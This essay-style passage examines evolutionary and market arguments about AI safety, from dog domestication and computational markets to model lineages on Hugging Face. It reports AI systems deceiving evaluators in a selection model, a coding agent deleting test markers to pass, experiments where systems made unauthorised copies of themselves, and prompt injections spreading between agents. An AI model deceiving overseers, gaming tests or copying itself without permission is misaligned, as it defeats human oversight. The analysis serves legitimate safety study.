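Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, they consider house cats only partly domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. Dogs are their main example of what such control can achieve. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least prevent it from breeding, so dogs that are aggressive towards people tend to leave fewer descendants. By the same reasoning, developers deciding what to release next are likely to reject an AI system that deceives or disobeys its users.

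People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. They claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Boudry also answers the objection that AI has too many breeders for anyone to be in control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that animal and plant breeding was nearly always decentralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced the old crop varieties and breeds, and because they wanted different things, the lineages diverged. This is a good reason to doubt that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type, but it is less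 reassuring if a single dangerous breed could do great harm.

Biologists disagree about whether domestication requires human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define it as evolution in response to a niche that people have created. They consider a population domestic if it can no longer sustain itself outside that niche, whether or not anyone wanted it there. They classify bed bugs as domestic because they live only in human buildings, but not horses, because herds can sustain themselves without people.

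By their figures, 76 to 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Domestication also didn't usually begin with a breeder's plan. Rice farming attracted the wild ancestors of chickens to people's fields, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. Boudry and Friederich's example of dogs and their owners therefore covers only part of the history of domestication and a fairly small share of today's dogs.

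Lord and colleagues write about organisms, but their definition can be tried on AI. Suppose an AI system began copying itself from server to server without permission. Boudry and Friederich would call it feral, because nobody would control its reproduction. It would still be domestic under Lord and colleagues' definition, because it could not last without the power stations and chip factories that people run. Like a bed bug, it could depend on people and still harm them. The reassurance in Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore has to come entirely from people's control over reproduction and from what those people select for.

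The broader definition also gives the optimists some support. If most dogs breed without our supervision and still live among us, a niche that people create may favour tolerance of people even when nobody chooses which animals breed. But free-living pigs do an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States and thrive despite intensive culling. An escaped population can be costly and very hard to remove even if it doesn't threaten civilisation.

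Selection by people can also have results that nobody intended. Plant breeders who made lupins tastier as animal feed also made them less resistant to insects. Some dog breeders favoured deformed skeletons so strongly that their dogs now rarely produce healthy puppies without a vet. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for one form of this, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Customers select AI systems in much the same way when they renew one subscription and cancel another, guiding the outcome only through the traits they notice.

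If AI systems did escape, their history under human control would still matter. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reviews what happens when farm animals and crops go wild, and finds that they do not simply turn back into their ancestors. Feral populations can adapt quickly, often after interbreeding with wild relatives or other domestic lines. Genes from 23 of the 25 most important domesticated plants have been found in wild populations. Gering and colleagues also suspect that some traits farmers favoured, such as fast growth, often help the escaped animals and plants.

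AI has no wild ancestor to return to. A feral AI system would start with the traits its developers had given it, which might include both a habit of obedience and considerable skill at programming. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. The biology of feral populations gives some reason to doubt that useful changes would take that long, but we can't infer from it how fast software would evolve or in which direction.

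### Aircraft, reactors and what buyers can see

A market has many breeders, and none of them controls the rest, so Boudry and Friederich need evidence that competition can favour safety. Hendrycks grants that it sometimes has, and Boudry and Friederich give two examples. Airlines compete for passengers who want to travel safely, and an airline that neglects safety can lose its reputation or go out of business. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards. It is now among the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy.

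Aviation and nuclear power became safer for different reasons. Passengers choose their airline and suffer in its crashes, so they can punish a dangerous one by avoiding it. People who buy electricity usually can't tell which reactor it came from, and an accident would harm neighbours who may never have been customers. Regulators had to do much of the selecting for safety in nuclear power, so it is a poor example of a market that makes itself safe. Boudry and Friederich count regulation and liability law, as well as consumers' wishes, among the necessary pressures.

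AI buyers can easily see whether a system is fast, cheap and pleasant to use, but rare faults are much harder to spot. A firm whose AI agent handles 1,000 conversations a day would wait nearly three years, on average, to encounter a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. Plane crashes are rare too, but investigators examine each one and publish what they find, so passengers can learn from crashes on other airlines. AI buyers would need something similar before they could select for safety as passengers do.

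Buyers may also not mind a harmful trait. If an AI sales agent misleads other people's customers, the firm that uses it may profit, at least until it is sued. Boudry accepts that companies could breed AI to be addictive, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be, but insists that human greed, not blind evolution, would then cause the harm. Even if that settles who is to blame, it doesn't reduce the harm.

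Selection can cause harm that nobody intends. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalized their agents for producing more text, whether or not the answers were right, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. Real buyers of arithmetic would soon notice the errors, but buyers of legal advice or medical summaries might take much longer.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from older technologies. First, engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and regulate each one, but an AI system that does almost anything can fail in almost any way. They answer that wide use also brings many kinds of test and many selectors, and they see no reason why these should all favour selfishness. Second, engineers can't fully explain how AI models work. They reply that breeders were equally ignorant before genetics, though they admit that this ignorance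 sometimes led potato breeders to produce poisonous plants.

### Putting human choice into a model

The economist Tyler Cowen had raised the matter of human choice soon after Hendrycks published his paper. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asked why Hendrycks's grave forecast rested on verbal argument when biology and economics both have many formal models. He wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they were already doing with GPT-4. Few people, in his view, would want a ruthless assistant any more than they want a ruthless employee. The model would also let people offer AI systems contracts that tie rewards to results. If the systems still did no useful work, people would stop investing in them.

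Some models now include human choice. In Lo and Zhao's model, people decide which AI systems to restore after a breakdown, and some helpfulness can spread if people can recognise it. This supports part of Cowen's hunch. The model leaves out the companies between users and AI systems, and Lo and Zhao say that its main quantities, such as how accurately people can identify helpful systems, remain hard to estimate.

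In Kenneth Harris's model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, AI systems design their successors, but people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. People therefore control reproduction, as Boudry and Friederich require. Even so, Harris finds that selection will favour deception as well as ability if fooling human evaluators increases a system's reproductive success beyond what its real ability would produce.

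Suppose evaluators give an honest system 7 points, which reflects its real ability. A second system deserves 6 but scores 8 by misleading them, so it gets the computing power, although everyone involved wanted the better system. A third system, as able as the first and as deceptive as the second, would score 9 and beat them both.

Harris suggests rewarding AI systems for objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of relying on human judgment. That would help with skills that a computer can check. It is harder to see how it would work for honesty or docility, the traits that the comparison with dogs relies on. Neither model includes the contracts that Cowen asked for, because the AI systems in them do not weigh rewards and respond to them.

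### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry's commentary on *Evolvable AI*, with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The commentary condensed Boudry's argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The two sides disagree about how close the danger is. One example that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the promising versions produce further versions. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

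Müller and colleagues reply that control over breeding is not enough, since tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters, and that the trade-off between usefulness and controllability adds to the risk. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the risk but answers that until recently all breeders judged by behaviour. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the damage from a badly bred farm animal usually stays on the farm, whereas a developer may run millions of copies of one AI model, all with the same fault. Boudry and Friederich themselves also expect that future AI systems, unlike dogs, will understand how people are selecting them.

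Müller and colleagues fear that deception, whether evolved or trained, would give AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain further abilities, including reproduction. Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive. A model trained on human writing will play a schemer in a story about scheming, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In biology, he argues, deception has to benefit the deceiver. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread because the deception works. He says a chatbot already in use gains no comparable benefit from deceiving anyone.

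That may be true of a single conversation. But developers also decide which weights and training methods to keep, partly based on models' answers. If evaluators approve misleading answers, developers are more likely to keep the methods that produced them, and deception then has the kind of feedback that Boudry finds in the moth. This can happen even if the AI system has no wish to survive. The same point weakens an earlier reply by Boudry and Friederich, who called it circular to explain selfish AI by supposing that an AI system already hides selfish aims. Harris's model doesn't require hidden aims, because evaluators' mistakes are enough to favor deception.

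Boudry's best evidence against this is that AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, and that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a system's behaviour matches what its developers intend. So detected deception probably does reduce a model's chances of survival. But companies can't retrain against deception they miss, and a better score could reflect more honesty or more skilful concealment.

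On timing, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make the ecosystem scenario possible. The experiments weaken any claim that AI needs a person's help to reproduce. They do not show a population evolving outside experiments, which would also require copies that vary, find computers to run on and survive for many generations.

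Even if that happened, Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. He argues that defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a disaster, that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and that well-behaved AI systems could hunt the feral ones. The record of computer viruses is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them do not vary, according to his own earlier classification with Friederich, so defenders have mostly been fighting hackers rather than evolution.

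*Evolvable AI* asks whether the world is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison. They say people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have closed those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to foresee. If feral AI is that hard to foresee, that is also a reason not to rely on spotting the danger in time.

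While experts disagree, Müller and colleagues want policy to start from the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since some think AI could cause society to collapse. They invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution also harms people, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from the pollution of fossil fuels burned in its place.

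His objection applies more to their version of the principle than to the declaration, which is limited to measures worth their cost. He also grants that an exception for true catastrophes may be reasonable. Both sides would ban releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, though Boudry thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose.

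## The view that markets can hold AI systems in a cooperative order

Both sides in the PNAS exchange would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Decades earlier, Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, proposed building similar programs, which would earn money from one another, buy computing time with it and copy themselves if they prospered. Software was becoming too complex for people to design in full, and Miller and Drexler hoped that evolution could produce it instead.

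They did not expect such programs to turn predatory, because they thought the rules of competition largely determine which behaviour lasts. Selection operates in both forests and markets, but different strategies succeed in each. On this view, Hendrycks is wrong to expect selection in general to produce selfishness, and anyone who wants cooperative AI should work on the rules.

### Con men, suckers and tit for tat

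Their simplest example is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two dealers who will never meet agree to swap goods by leaving bags at set places. Each does better by leaving an empty bag, whatever the other does. In the version the political scientist Robert Axelrod used, both dealers score 3 points if both bags are full and 1 if both are empty. If only one dealer cheats, the cheater scores 5 and the other scores 0.

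Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play each other repeatedly, for about 200 moves a game. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. Miller and Drexler later simulated a population in which programs with higher scores produced more copies. It contained tit for tat, "suckers" that always cooperate and "con men" that always cheat. The con men multiplied while there were many suckers to exploit, then ran out of victims, and tit for tat drove them to extinction.

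This is because two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each over 200 moves, while two con men earn 200 each. When a con man meets a tit-for-tat player, he wins by only 204 to 199. Tit-for-tat players among con men therefore score higher on average once they make up more than about one player in 400, because they earn so many points in their rare meetings with each other. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade.

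All this depends on players recognising one another. Tit for tat cooperates on its first move with any new player, so a con man who could take a new name before every move could exploit it every time, scoring 1,000 points instead of 204. Software can change its name far more easily than a shopkeeper can. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on the economic institutions artificial agents could use, treats copying and the difficulty of telling individual agents apart as pressing problems.

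### Predators, traders and programs

Animals can take food by force, so predators evolve better "teeth", which for Miller and Drexler include a cheetah's legs, and prey evolve better "armour", which includes a skunk's smell. Plants also waste resources competing. Trees build huge trunks largely to reach light that their neighbours would otherwise block. If all plants stayed low, they could store the energy as sugar or starch instead.

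In an idealised market, nobody can take goods without the owner's consent, so traders must offer something in return. Sellers therefore advertise to attract buyers, unlike gazelles, which have no reason to attract cheetahs. Sellers of the same product still harm one another, but by competing to serve customers. According to this argument, the strategy that lasts in such a market is to be "productive and wary". Frauds do well at first because many buyers are careless. But careful buyers lose less money, so they come to account for more of the trade, and frauds run short of victims. Trademarks and consumer magazines make it easier for buyers to be careful.

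Human markets only approximate this ideal, since the police do not catch every thief. Miller and Drexler argued that in software, a ban on theft could be as firm as a law of physics. Programmers can use encapsulation to prevent one program from accessing another's memory, and cryptography to make money and trademarks impossible to forge.

When a business method makes money in the human economy, the money goes to the people who use it, and the method spreads only as well as others can imitate it. In a computational market, a successful program would own its earnings and could spend them on slightly modified copies of itself, so selection would be faster and more direct than among firms. Miller and Drexler conceded that this resembled "social Darwinism" more than human society does, but programs, unlike people, would not suffer when they went broke.

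Encapsulation protects today's AI agents less well than the 1988 paper assumed. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words, so an attacker can take control of an agent by sending it a message, without touching its memory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes text attacks in which each compromised agent automatically forwards the malicious instructions to others. In another attack, a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The 1988 paper assumed that simple rules could exclude theft but not fraud. Excluding theft achieves much less when a fraudulent message can make an agent hand over its money.

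Miller and Drexler also claimed that computational markets would have nothing like pollution, because processing time, memory and bandwidth can all have owners. That is plausible for programs that only sell one another calculations, but it fails for AI agents that act in the wider world. The rule that exchange must be voluntary protects only the parties to the exchange, so it would not stop a hotel's agent from paying another agent to write a thousand false reviews. Both agents would gain and neither would have cheated the other, but travellers who believed the reviews would be harmed.

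### Eurisko's parasites

A population of programs can reward behaviour that is useless to everyone, even when there are no outsiders to exploit. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat found this with Eurisko, a program of competing rules of thumb. Some rules dealt with a subject, such as war games or the design of computer chips. Others altered old rules to make new ones and scored rules for "interestingness". Rules with higher scores received more computing time.

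One rule in Eurisko reached the highest possible score without doing any useful work, by listing itself as a creator of rules the system already rated as interesting. Lenat reported that Eurisko consistently got stuck in various kinds of loops during long runs. He limited the problem by adjusting rules by hand and excluding some of them from evolution.

Miller and Drexler objected that a protected judge cannot improve. Forbidding rules from rewarding themselves would not be enough either, because two rules could reward each other, or a rule could pass some of its computing time back to a judge that favoured it. They proposed a currency that rules could earn and spend but not create. Each rule would pay for its computing time and for help from other rules, and would charge its users.

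Suppose two useless rules hold 10 credits each, and each spends 1 credit a round on computing. However much they pay each other, together they lose 2 credits a round and will run out after ten rounds, even if nobody detects the collusion. New money comes from outside the system, ultimately from people who pay for results, so people can guide the system without judging every step.

This stops programs from awarding themselves credit, but it does not stop a program from fooling a customer. A useless program stays solvent as long as someone outside believes it is useful, much as the AI systems in Harris's model gain computing power by misleading their evaluators. Miller and Drexler expected competition to eliminate most such waste, but they listed fraud among the problems they had not solved. To abolish fraud, an authority would have to understand every promise one program could make to another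 and know what would count as keeping it. Miller and Drexler also left open how to deal with monopolies, booms and slumps, and public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid.

### Services instead of organisms

Three decades later, Drexler gave up the idea that programs should own money and copy themselves. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a task, including designing other AI systems. An animal has to survive and reproduce, so it needs general life skills. A service can start as a downloaded file, run when someone needs it and stop when the job is done. Developers keep it if it suits its purpose, and it does not have to seek its own survival.

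Drexler expects competition to make such systems narrower, because unnecessary abilities cost money. Vehicles are specialized in a similar way, since no single design can match both a racing car's speed and a bus's capacity. He also wants services to check one another, with some proposing plans and others competing to find faults in them. A service that cannot learn or negotiate while it works has little opportunity to collude with its critics.

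The prediction about narrowness has held up poorly. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, but a single large language model can now do both. Developers have found it worthwhile to train one general model and adapt it to many jobs. They can still confine it to a narrow role through instructions and further training, but many of its other abilities remain in the weights, so competition to cut costs has not removed them as he expected.

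Drexler's argument about control holds up better. Hendrycks expects competition to force managers to hand over ever more decisions. Drexler agrees when speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading, but thinks strategic decisions are different because they usually allow time for thought. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options, and people could approve in advance a strategy that allows very fast responses. This answers the claim that people must give up strategic decisions to keep pace, but the answer is weaker if they cannot evaluate the options and simply accept the first one listed.

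Drexler acknowledges that a world of services may not be safe by default. Competition for market share could produce perversely seductive systems, as it already produces news that goes viral regardless of its truth and foods that stimulate appetite regardless of their effect on health. He also accepts that evolutionary pressure could turn simpler systems into powerful agents that nobody planned, as it did with our own ancestors.

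### Designing an economy for AI agents

Recent proposals return to the idea of software that trades. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) examine markets in which AI agents deal with one another on behalf of people and organisations. Two travellers' assistants might bid for the same holiday flat, and one might accept payment to let the other have it. They ask whether someone designs such an economy or it develops unplanned, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events in it affect the human economy. They expect a vast, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy unless something changes.

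Several of their proposals resemble the 1988 design. If one agent answers a user with the help of a second, which relied on a third, payment should pass back along the chain. They expect this to encourage agents to specialise and develop niches, though it is unclear whether a market has room for many models. They also want a good reputation to be worth more than the profit from a single fraud, so a marketplace could give an agent a digitally signed record of its completed sales to show to the next buyer. An agent that cheated could still change its name, but it would then lose this record. Regulators could also revoke these credentials, or even outlaw trade with unregistered agents.

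Credentials do not prevent fast trading from doing great harm to outsiders. In May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that high-speed trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not cause it. They could do this without stealing anything. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread, but they admit that a completely sealed economy would be useless. Designers can therefore reduce this kind of harm but cannot rule it out, as Miller and Drexler hoped they could.

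People could also lose ground through honest trades. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Equal budgets would help, but a better agent could still bid more skilfully, and people without an agent could miss out altogether.

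Equal budgets might not keep people economically useful either. Suppose a translator charges $40 an hour and an AI agent offers the same work for $1. The customer and the agent's owner both gain, but the translator now has little to bargain with, because each side's bargaining power in a voluntary trade depends on how well it could manage without the other. Secure property rights would protect what the translator already owns, but would not oblige anyone to hire them. In Miller and Drexler's market, people kept their influence because money came from them, and programs had to please them to get it. That influence would shrink if agents earned most of their income from other agents. Hammond and colleagues think AI systems may come to deal with one another more than with people, because other AI systems are cheaper, respond faster and are always available.

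### Who keeps the rules

If the rules decide which behaviour lasts, the most successful participants have good reason to change those rules. Miller and Drexler saw this danger in human politics, where candidates can win votes by selling out to special interests. They doubted that democracy would work better among programs, because if every program had a vote, someone would immediately create vast numbers of them just to vote. Tomašev and colleagues face a similar problem with schemes that give every person a share, and suggest requiring proof that a unique human is behind each claim.

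Miller and Drexler suggested letting programs choose between markets with different rules, so that attractive rules would spread. But a market can attract traders by allowing deals that harm outsiders, who have no say in the choice. The barrier around an agent economy has the same weakness, because a firm that lets its agents trade more freely than its rivals do may profit while everyone shares the risk. Tomašev and colleagues observe that no single actor controls how permeable the barrier is, so changing it requires many parties to coordinate.

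A cooperative market may restrain selfish programs, but something outside the market has to keep it cooperative while powerful firms, and perhaps powerful AI systems, press for exceptions. This is the weakest point in the market view, since Hendrycks's argument about competitive pressure then applies to the rule-makers. The view still improves on an appeal to evolution alone, because it identifies what people would have to defend, such as property, identity and the interests of outsiders.

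Researchers have begun to test market rules experimentally, as Miller and Drexler recommended. *Diagon* (2026) presents a test market in which AI agents bid for tasks and carry them out at their own expense, while researchers vary the rules. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) argues that people need to align the market as well as the agents. Payment can also create dangers. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) designs rewards for a long-lived personal assistant and treats the agent's own continuation as a possible incentive. It warns that designers must then limit the incentive for self-preservation, one of the traits that Hendrycks expects competition to favour.

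### How the same competition can select for different traits

Hammond and colleagues explain in more detail how rules affect the character of AI agents. They compare training, which adjusts an individual model, to the development of a single organism. Developers, customers and regulators then decide which models to use, copy or ban, a process closer to natural selection. Either process can produce bad dispositions, and much depends on how success is measured.

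Suppose an agent can raise its rival's costs by $3 by spending $1 on computing time it does not need. If its developer judges it by its own profit, the purchase wastes $1. If the developer keeps whichever of the two agents finishes ahead, the purchase improves the agent's position by $2. Selection on relative performance can therefore favour spite even in a market where nobody steals and every trade is voluntary. A developer could avoid this by changing the measure, which supports the view that rules matter. Hammond and colleagues still consider it an open question whether rewarding AI agents for relative performance makes them more prone to conflict in practice.

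Cooperation in a market depends on the models as well as the rules, because models enter with dispositions they learned elsewhere, including from human writing, which contains plenty of vengefulness and often wrongly assumes that one side's gain must be the other's loss. In one experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, populations of different language models played the same cooperation game over several generations. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout, while Gemini agents often fell below 60%. Evidently, the same rules can sustain cooperation with one model and not with another.

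Competition can also give AI agents abilities that their developers did not ask for. Agents have to improve as they exploit one another's weaknesses, and even a simple game of hide-and-seek has led to sophisticated tool use and coordination. Hammond and colleagues suggest training agents in situations where cooperation benefits them, starting with easy ones and progressing to harder ones. Developers could then test whether an agent still cooperates when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

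### Measuring the whole population

Testing agents individually can miss dangers that arise only when many interact. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whole networks, including how much AI systems interact with each other and which systems the others depend on most, since agents that run on the same model share its flaws.

In *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), Geist, Meyer and colleagues propose assessing the risks of AI applications with indicators from theoretical ecology, the mathematical study of how populations grow and interact. They illustrate the approach with three indicators derived from models of populations and ecosystems. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a separate, deliberately simple model in which agents that collaborate to break into computers multiply rapidly only once their number passes a threshold, which shows why population size could matter.

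Population measures of this kind, like claims about selection, depend on the unit chosen. A thousand running copies of one model could count as a thousand individuals for measuring electricity use, or as one for counting separate flaws.

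## Whether AI models and firms vary and inherit as organisms do

Selection requires variation. Exact copies of an AI model don't vary, so the evolution of AI models depends on the differences that arise when developers make a new model from an old one.

### How one model descends from another

Fine-tuning comes closest to ordinary reproduction, because the new model starts as a copy of an existing one. Developers also make quantised versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a base model's behaviour without changing its original weights. In each case the new model has one parent, so the records form a branching tree.

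Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight. It usually works best when the models are fine-tuned versions of the same base. A merged model has several parents, as in sexual reproduction. But a child inherits whole genes, so a rare gene can survive unchanged for many generations, whereas averaging dilutes rare differences in the weights. If every new model were the average of two others picked at random, the variance of each weight would halve in every generation. Selection would soon have few differences left to act on unless fine-tuning kept adding new ones.

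Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. The two models can differ in size and design. Any customer of a commercial model can collect its outputs, so a student can acquire a trait from a teacher whose owner keeps the weights secret.

Merging complicates the family tree of models by joining branches, and distillation does so by adding links that may not be recorded. A developer might take one company's open-weight model and fine-tune it on 100,000 answers from a rival's model. The resulting model's weights descend from the first company's model, but much of its way of answering comes from the rival's. If dozens of developers did the same and the rival then went bankrupt, its lineage of weights would end while its model's way of answering became more common. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance face the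 same problem, and often track the resistance gene rather than the bacterial strain that carries it.

### Two million models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of open models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models on it and traced their family trees from the parents that developers had listed. IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 were quantised versions and five were fine-tuned, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had offspring of their own. Some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

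Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, a set of labels that includes its licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. They compared the words in these labels, giving rare words more weight, and did the same with the models' documentation pages, called model cards. Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and the resemblance weakened with each generation between them.

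They also found that siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Ordinary inheritance with random mutation would not produce this pattern, so the changes have a direction. If a parent had 100 labels and each had a 10% chance of changing at random in a child, the child would share about 90 labels with its parent, but two siblings would share only about 81, because their changes would be independent. If every child instead changed the same ten labels in the same way, siblings would match on all 100 and still share only 90 with the parent.

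Labels are a poor substitute for weights, though. Some fine-tuning software writes documentation automatically, and about 30% of derived models have cards marked as automatically generated. Two sibling models made with the same tool could have matching descriptions but behave differently. The study gives good evidence of heredity and directed change in how developers describe their models, but weaker evidence about how the models behave.

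Licences showed the clearest direction of change. About 15% of some 320,000 parent–child pairs had different licences, and the researchers could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The restrictive licences of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models come near the start of this order, while permissive and share-alike licences come later. Some of these changes may break the parent developer's terms. Models also tended to go from supporting many languages to supporting a few, usually including English. A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's.

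Laufer and colleagues take these trends as signs of environmental pressure, such as demand for English-language products. But a difference between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Licences would change in this way even if every model had the same number of offspring, as long as the people who fine-tune models prefer permissive terms or don't bother to copy the old ones. To detect selection, researchers would have to compare how many descendants models with different licences have.

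If models gradually lost safety training from parent to child, as they lose documentation, unsafe models could become common without any advantage in the market. Developers evidently can't count on a model's descendants to inherit its licence conditions, and the same may be true of its safety training.

### Selection, learning and search

Directed changes can also make a population adapt much faster. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms in one mathematical model. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed and the better-adapted individuals multiply. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they also choose how many variants of themselves to try and keep the best one.

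In the model, individuals choose between two actions in every generation. One action turns out to be right for everybody, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action is right 60% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 60% of members choose it. A lineage that always chose it would die out the first time it failed. Any other split costs the lineage some growth:

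R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is the probability that the first action is right, f is the share of the lineage that chooses it, and R is the growth lost in each generation, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret. R is zero when f equals p. When p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, R is about 0.08, or roughly 8% less growth per generation.

They then suppose that the environment changes, so that the first action is right 60% of the time instead of 40%. Only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best. Natural selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the population's regret, because the few well-adapted individuals first have to become common. If the others can learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, the population needs about 22 generations. If they also try one variant per generation, which closes up to half of the gap,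 it needs 6.2. Trying ten variants per generation reduces that only to 3.9.

This ranking holds in the long run if learning is fast enough. Learning must close more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap in each generation, where Δ is the growth advantage of the well-adapted individuals. In the example, the threshold is 7.8%. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needs about 223 generations, more than natural selection alone needs.

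The comparison somewhat favours learning and search over natural selection. The model has no mutation, so natural selection can never find a behaviour that nobody has at the start, while learning and search always move in the right direction. Lo and Zhao drop the second assumption by letting the evaluator reward the wrong target. The agents then settle on that target, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Natural selection eventually corrects the error, because it depends on real outcomes, but it can be very slow. If the evaluator rewards a share of 55% when the best is 60%, a correctly adapted lineage has an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

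Similarly, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program whose coding agents rewrite themselves, one agent got a perfect score on a test that checked for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

AI development today mixes all three mechanisms. Customers and developers choose among finished models. Training changes the weights that developers then copy, so later models inherit what earlier ones learned. A developer who fine-tunes ten versions and keeps the best is searching among variants, although a person rather than the AI system decides how many to try. What a model picks up during a conversation disappears unless someone saves it or trains on it.

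### Routines as the genes of firms

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that routines do for firms what genes do for organisms. A routine is a firm's settled way of doing something, such as setting prices or deciding how much to spend on research. At an AI company, it might be the tests that a model must pass before release. Routines are harder to copy than a file of model weights, but they persist when staff leave, which provides heredity. Firms that are doing badly look for better routines, which provides variation. Profitable firms grow, so their routines govern a larger share of the industry even if those firms never produce new ones.

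In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) considers the problems that prompted the book still open. One of them is how closely to follow biology. Nelson and Winter called economic evolution Lamarckian because firms learn and keep what they have learned. Hodgson and Knudsen, in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, accept that routines can change within a firm but reject the label. In the strict sense, Lamarckian inheritance requires a change in the body to alter what the body passes on. When staff revise a routine, they directly alter what the firm passes on. The same difficulty arises with AI models, whose weights both change in training and pass to their descendants, so Lo and Zhao use the term loosely.

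In *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, Nelson (2005) examined the proposal that culture and business practice have mechanisms that closely match those in biology. He later advised economists to start with what they observe in business rather than fit it to a theory from biology. For AI, that means finding out what people copy before deciding what counts as a gene.

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the whole comparison between firms and organisms in a 1952 article, thirty years before Nelson and Winter's book. Levallois describes the article in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*. One of Penrose's targets was Armen Alchian, who had likened economic competition to natural selection. She argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that biological analogies leave out the main cause of what firms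 do, people's decisions in pursuit of profit.

Human intention doesn't rule out selection, as Godfrey-Smith argued, so Penrose's objection is stronger as a warning about what selection can explain. If an AI company adds a feature because its managers correctly expect customers to like it, their foresight explains why the feature exists, and selection explains only why it became common.

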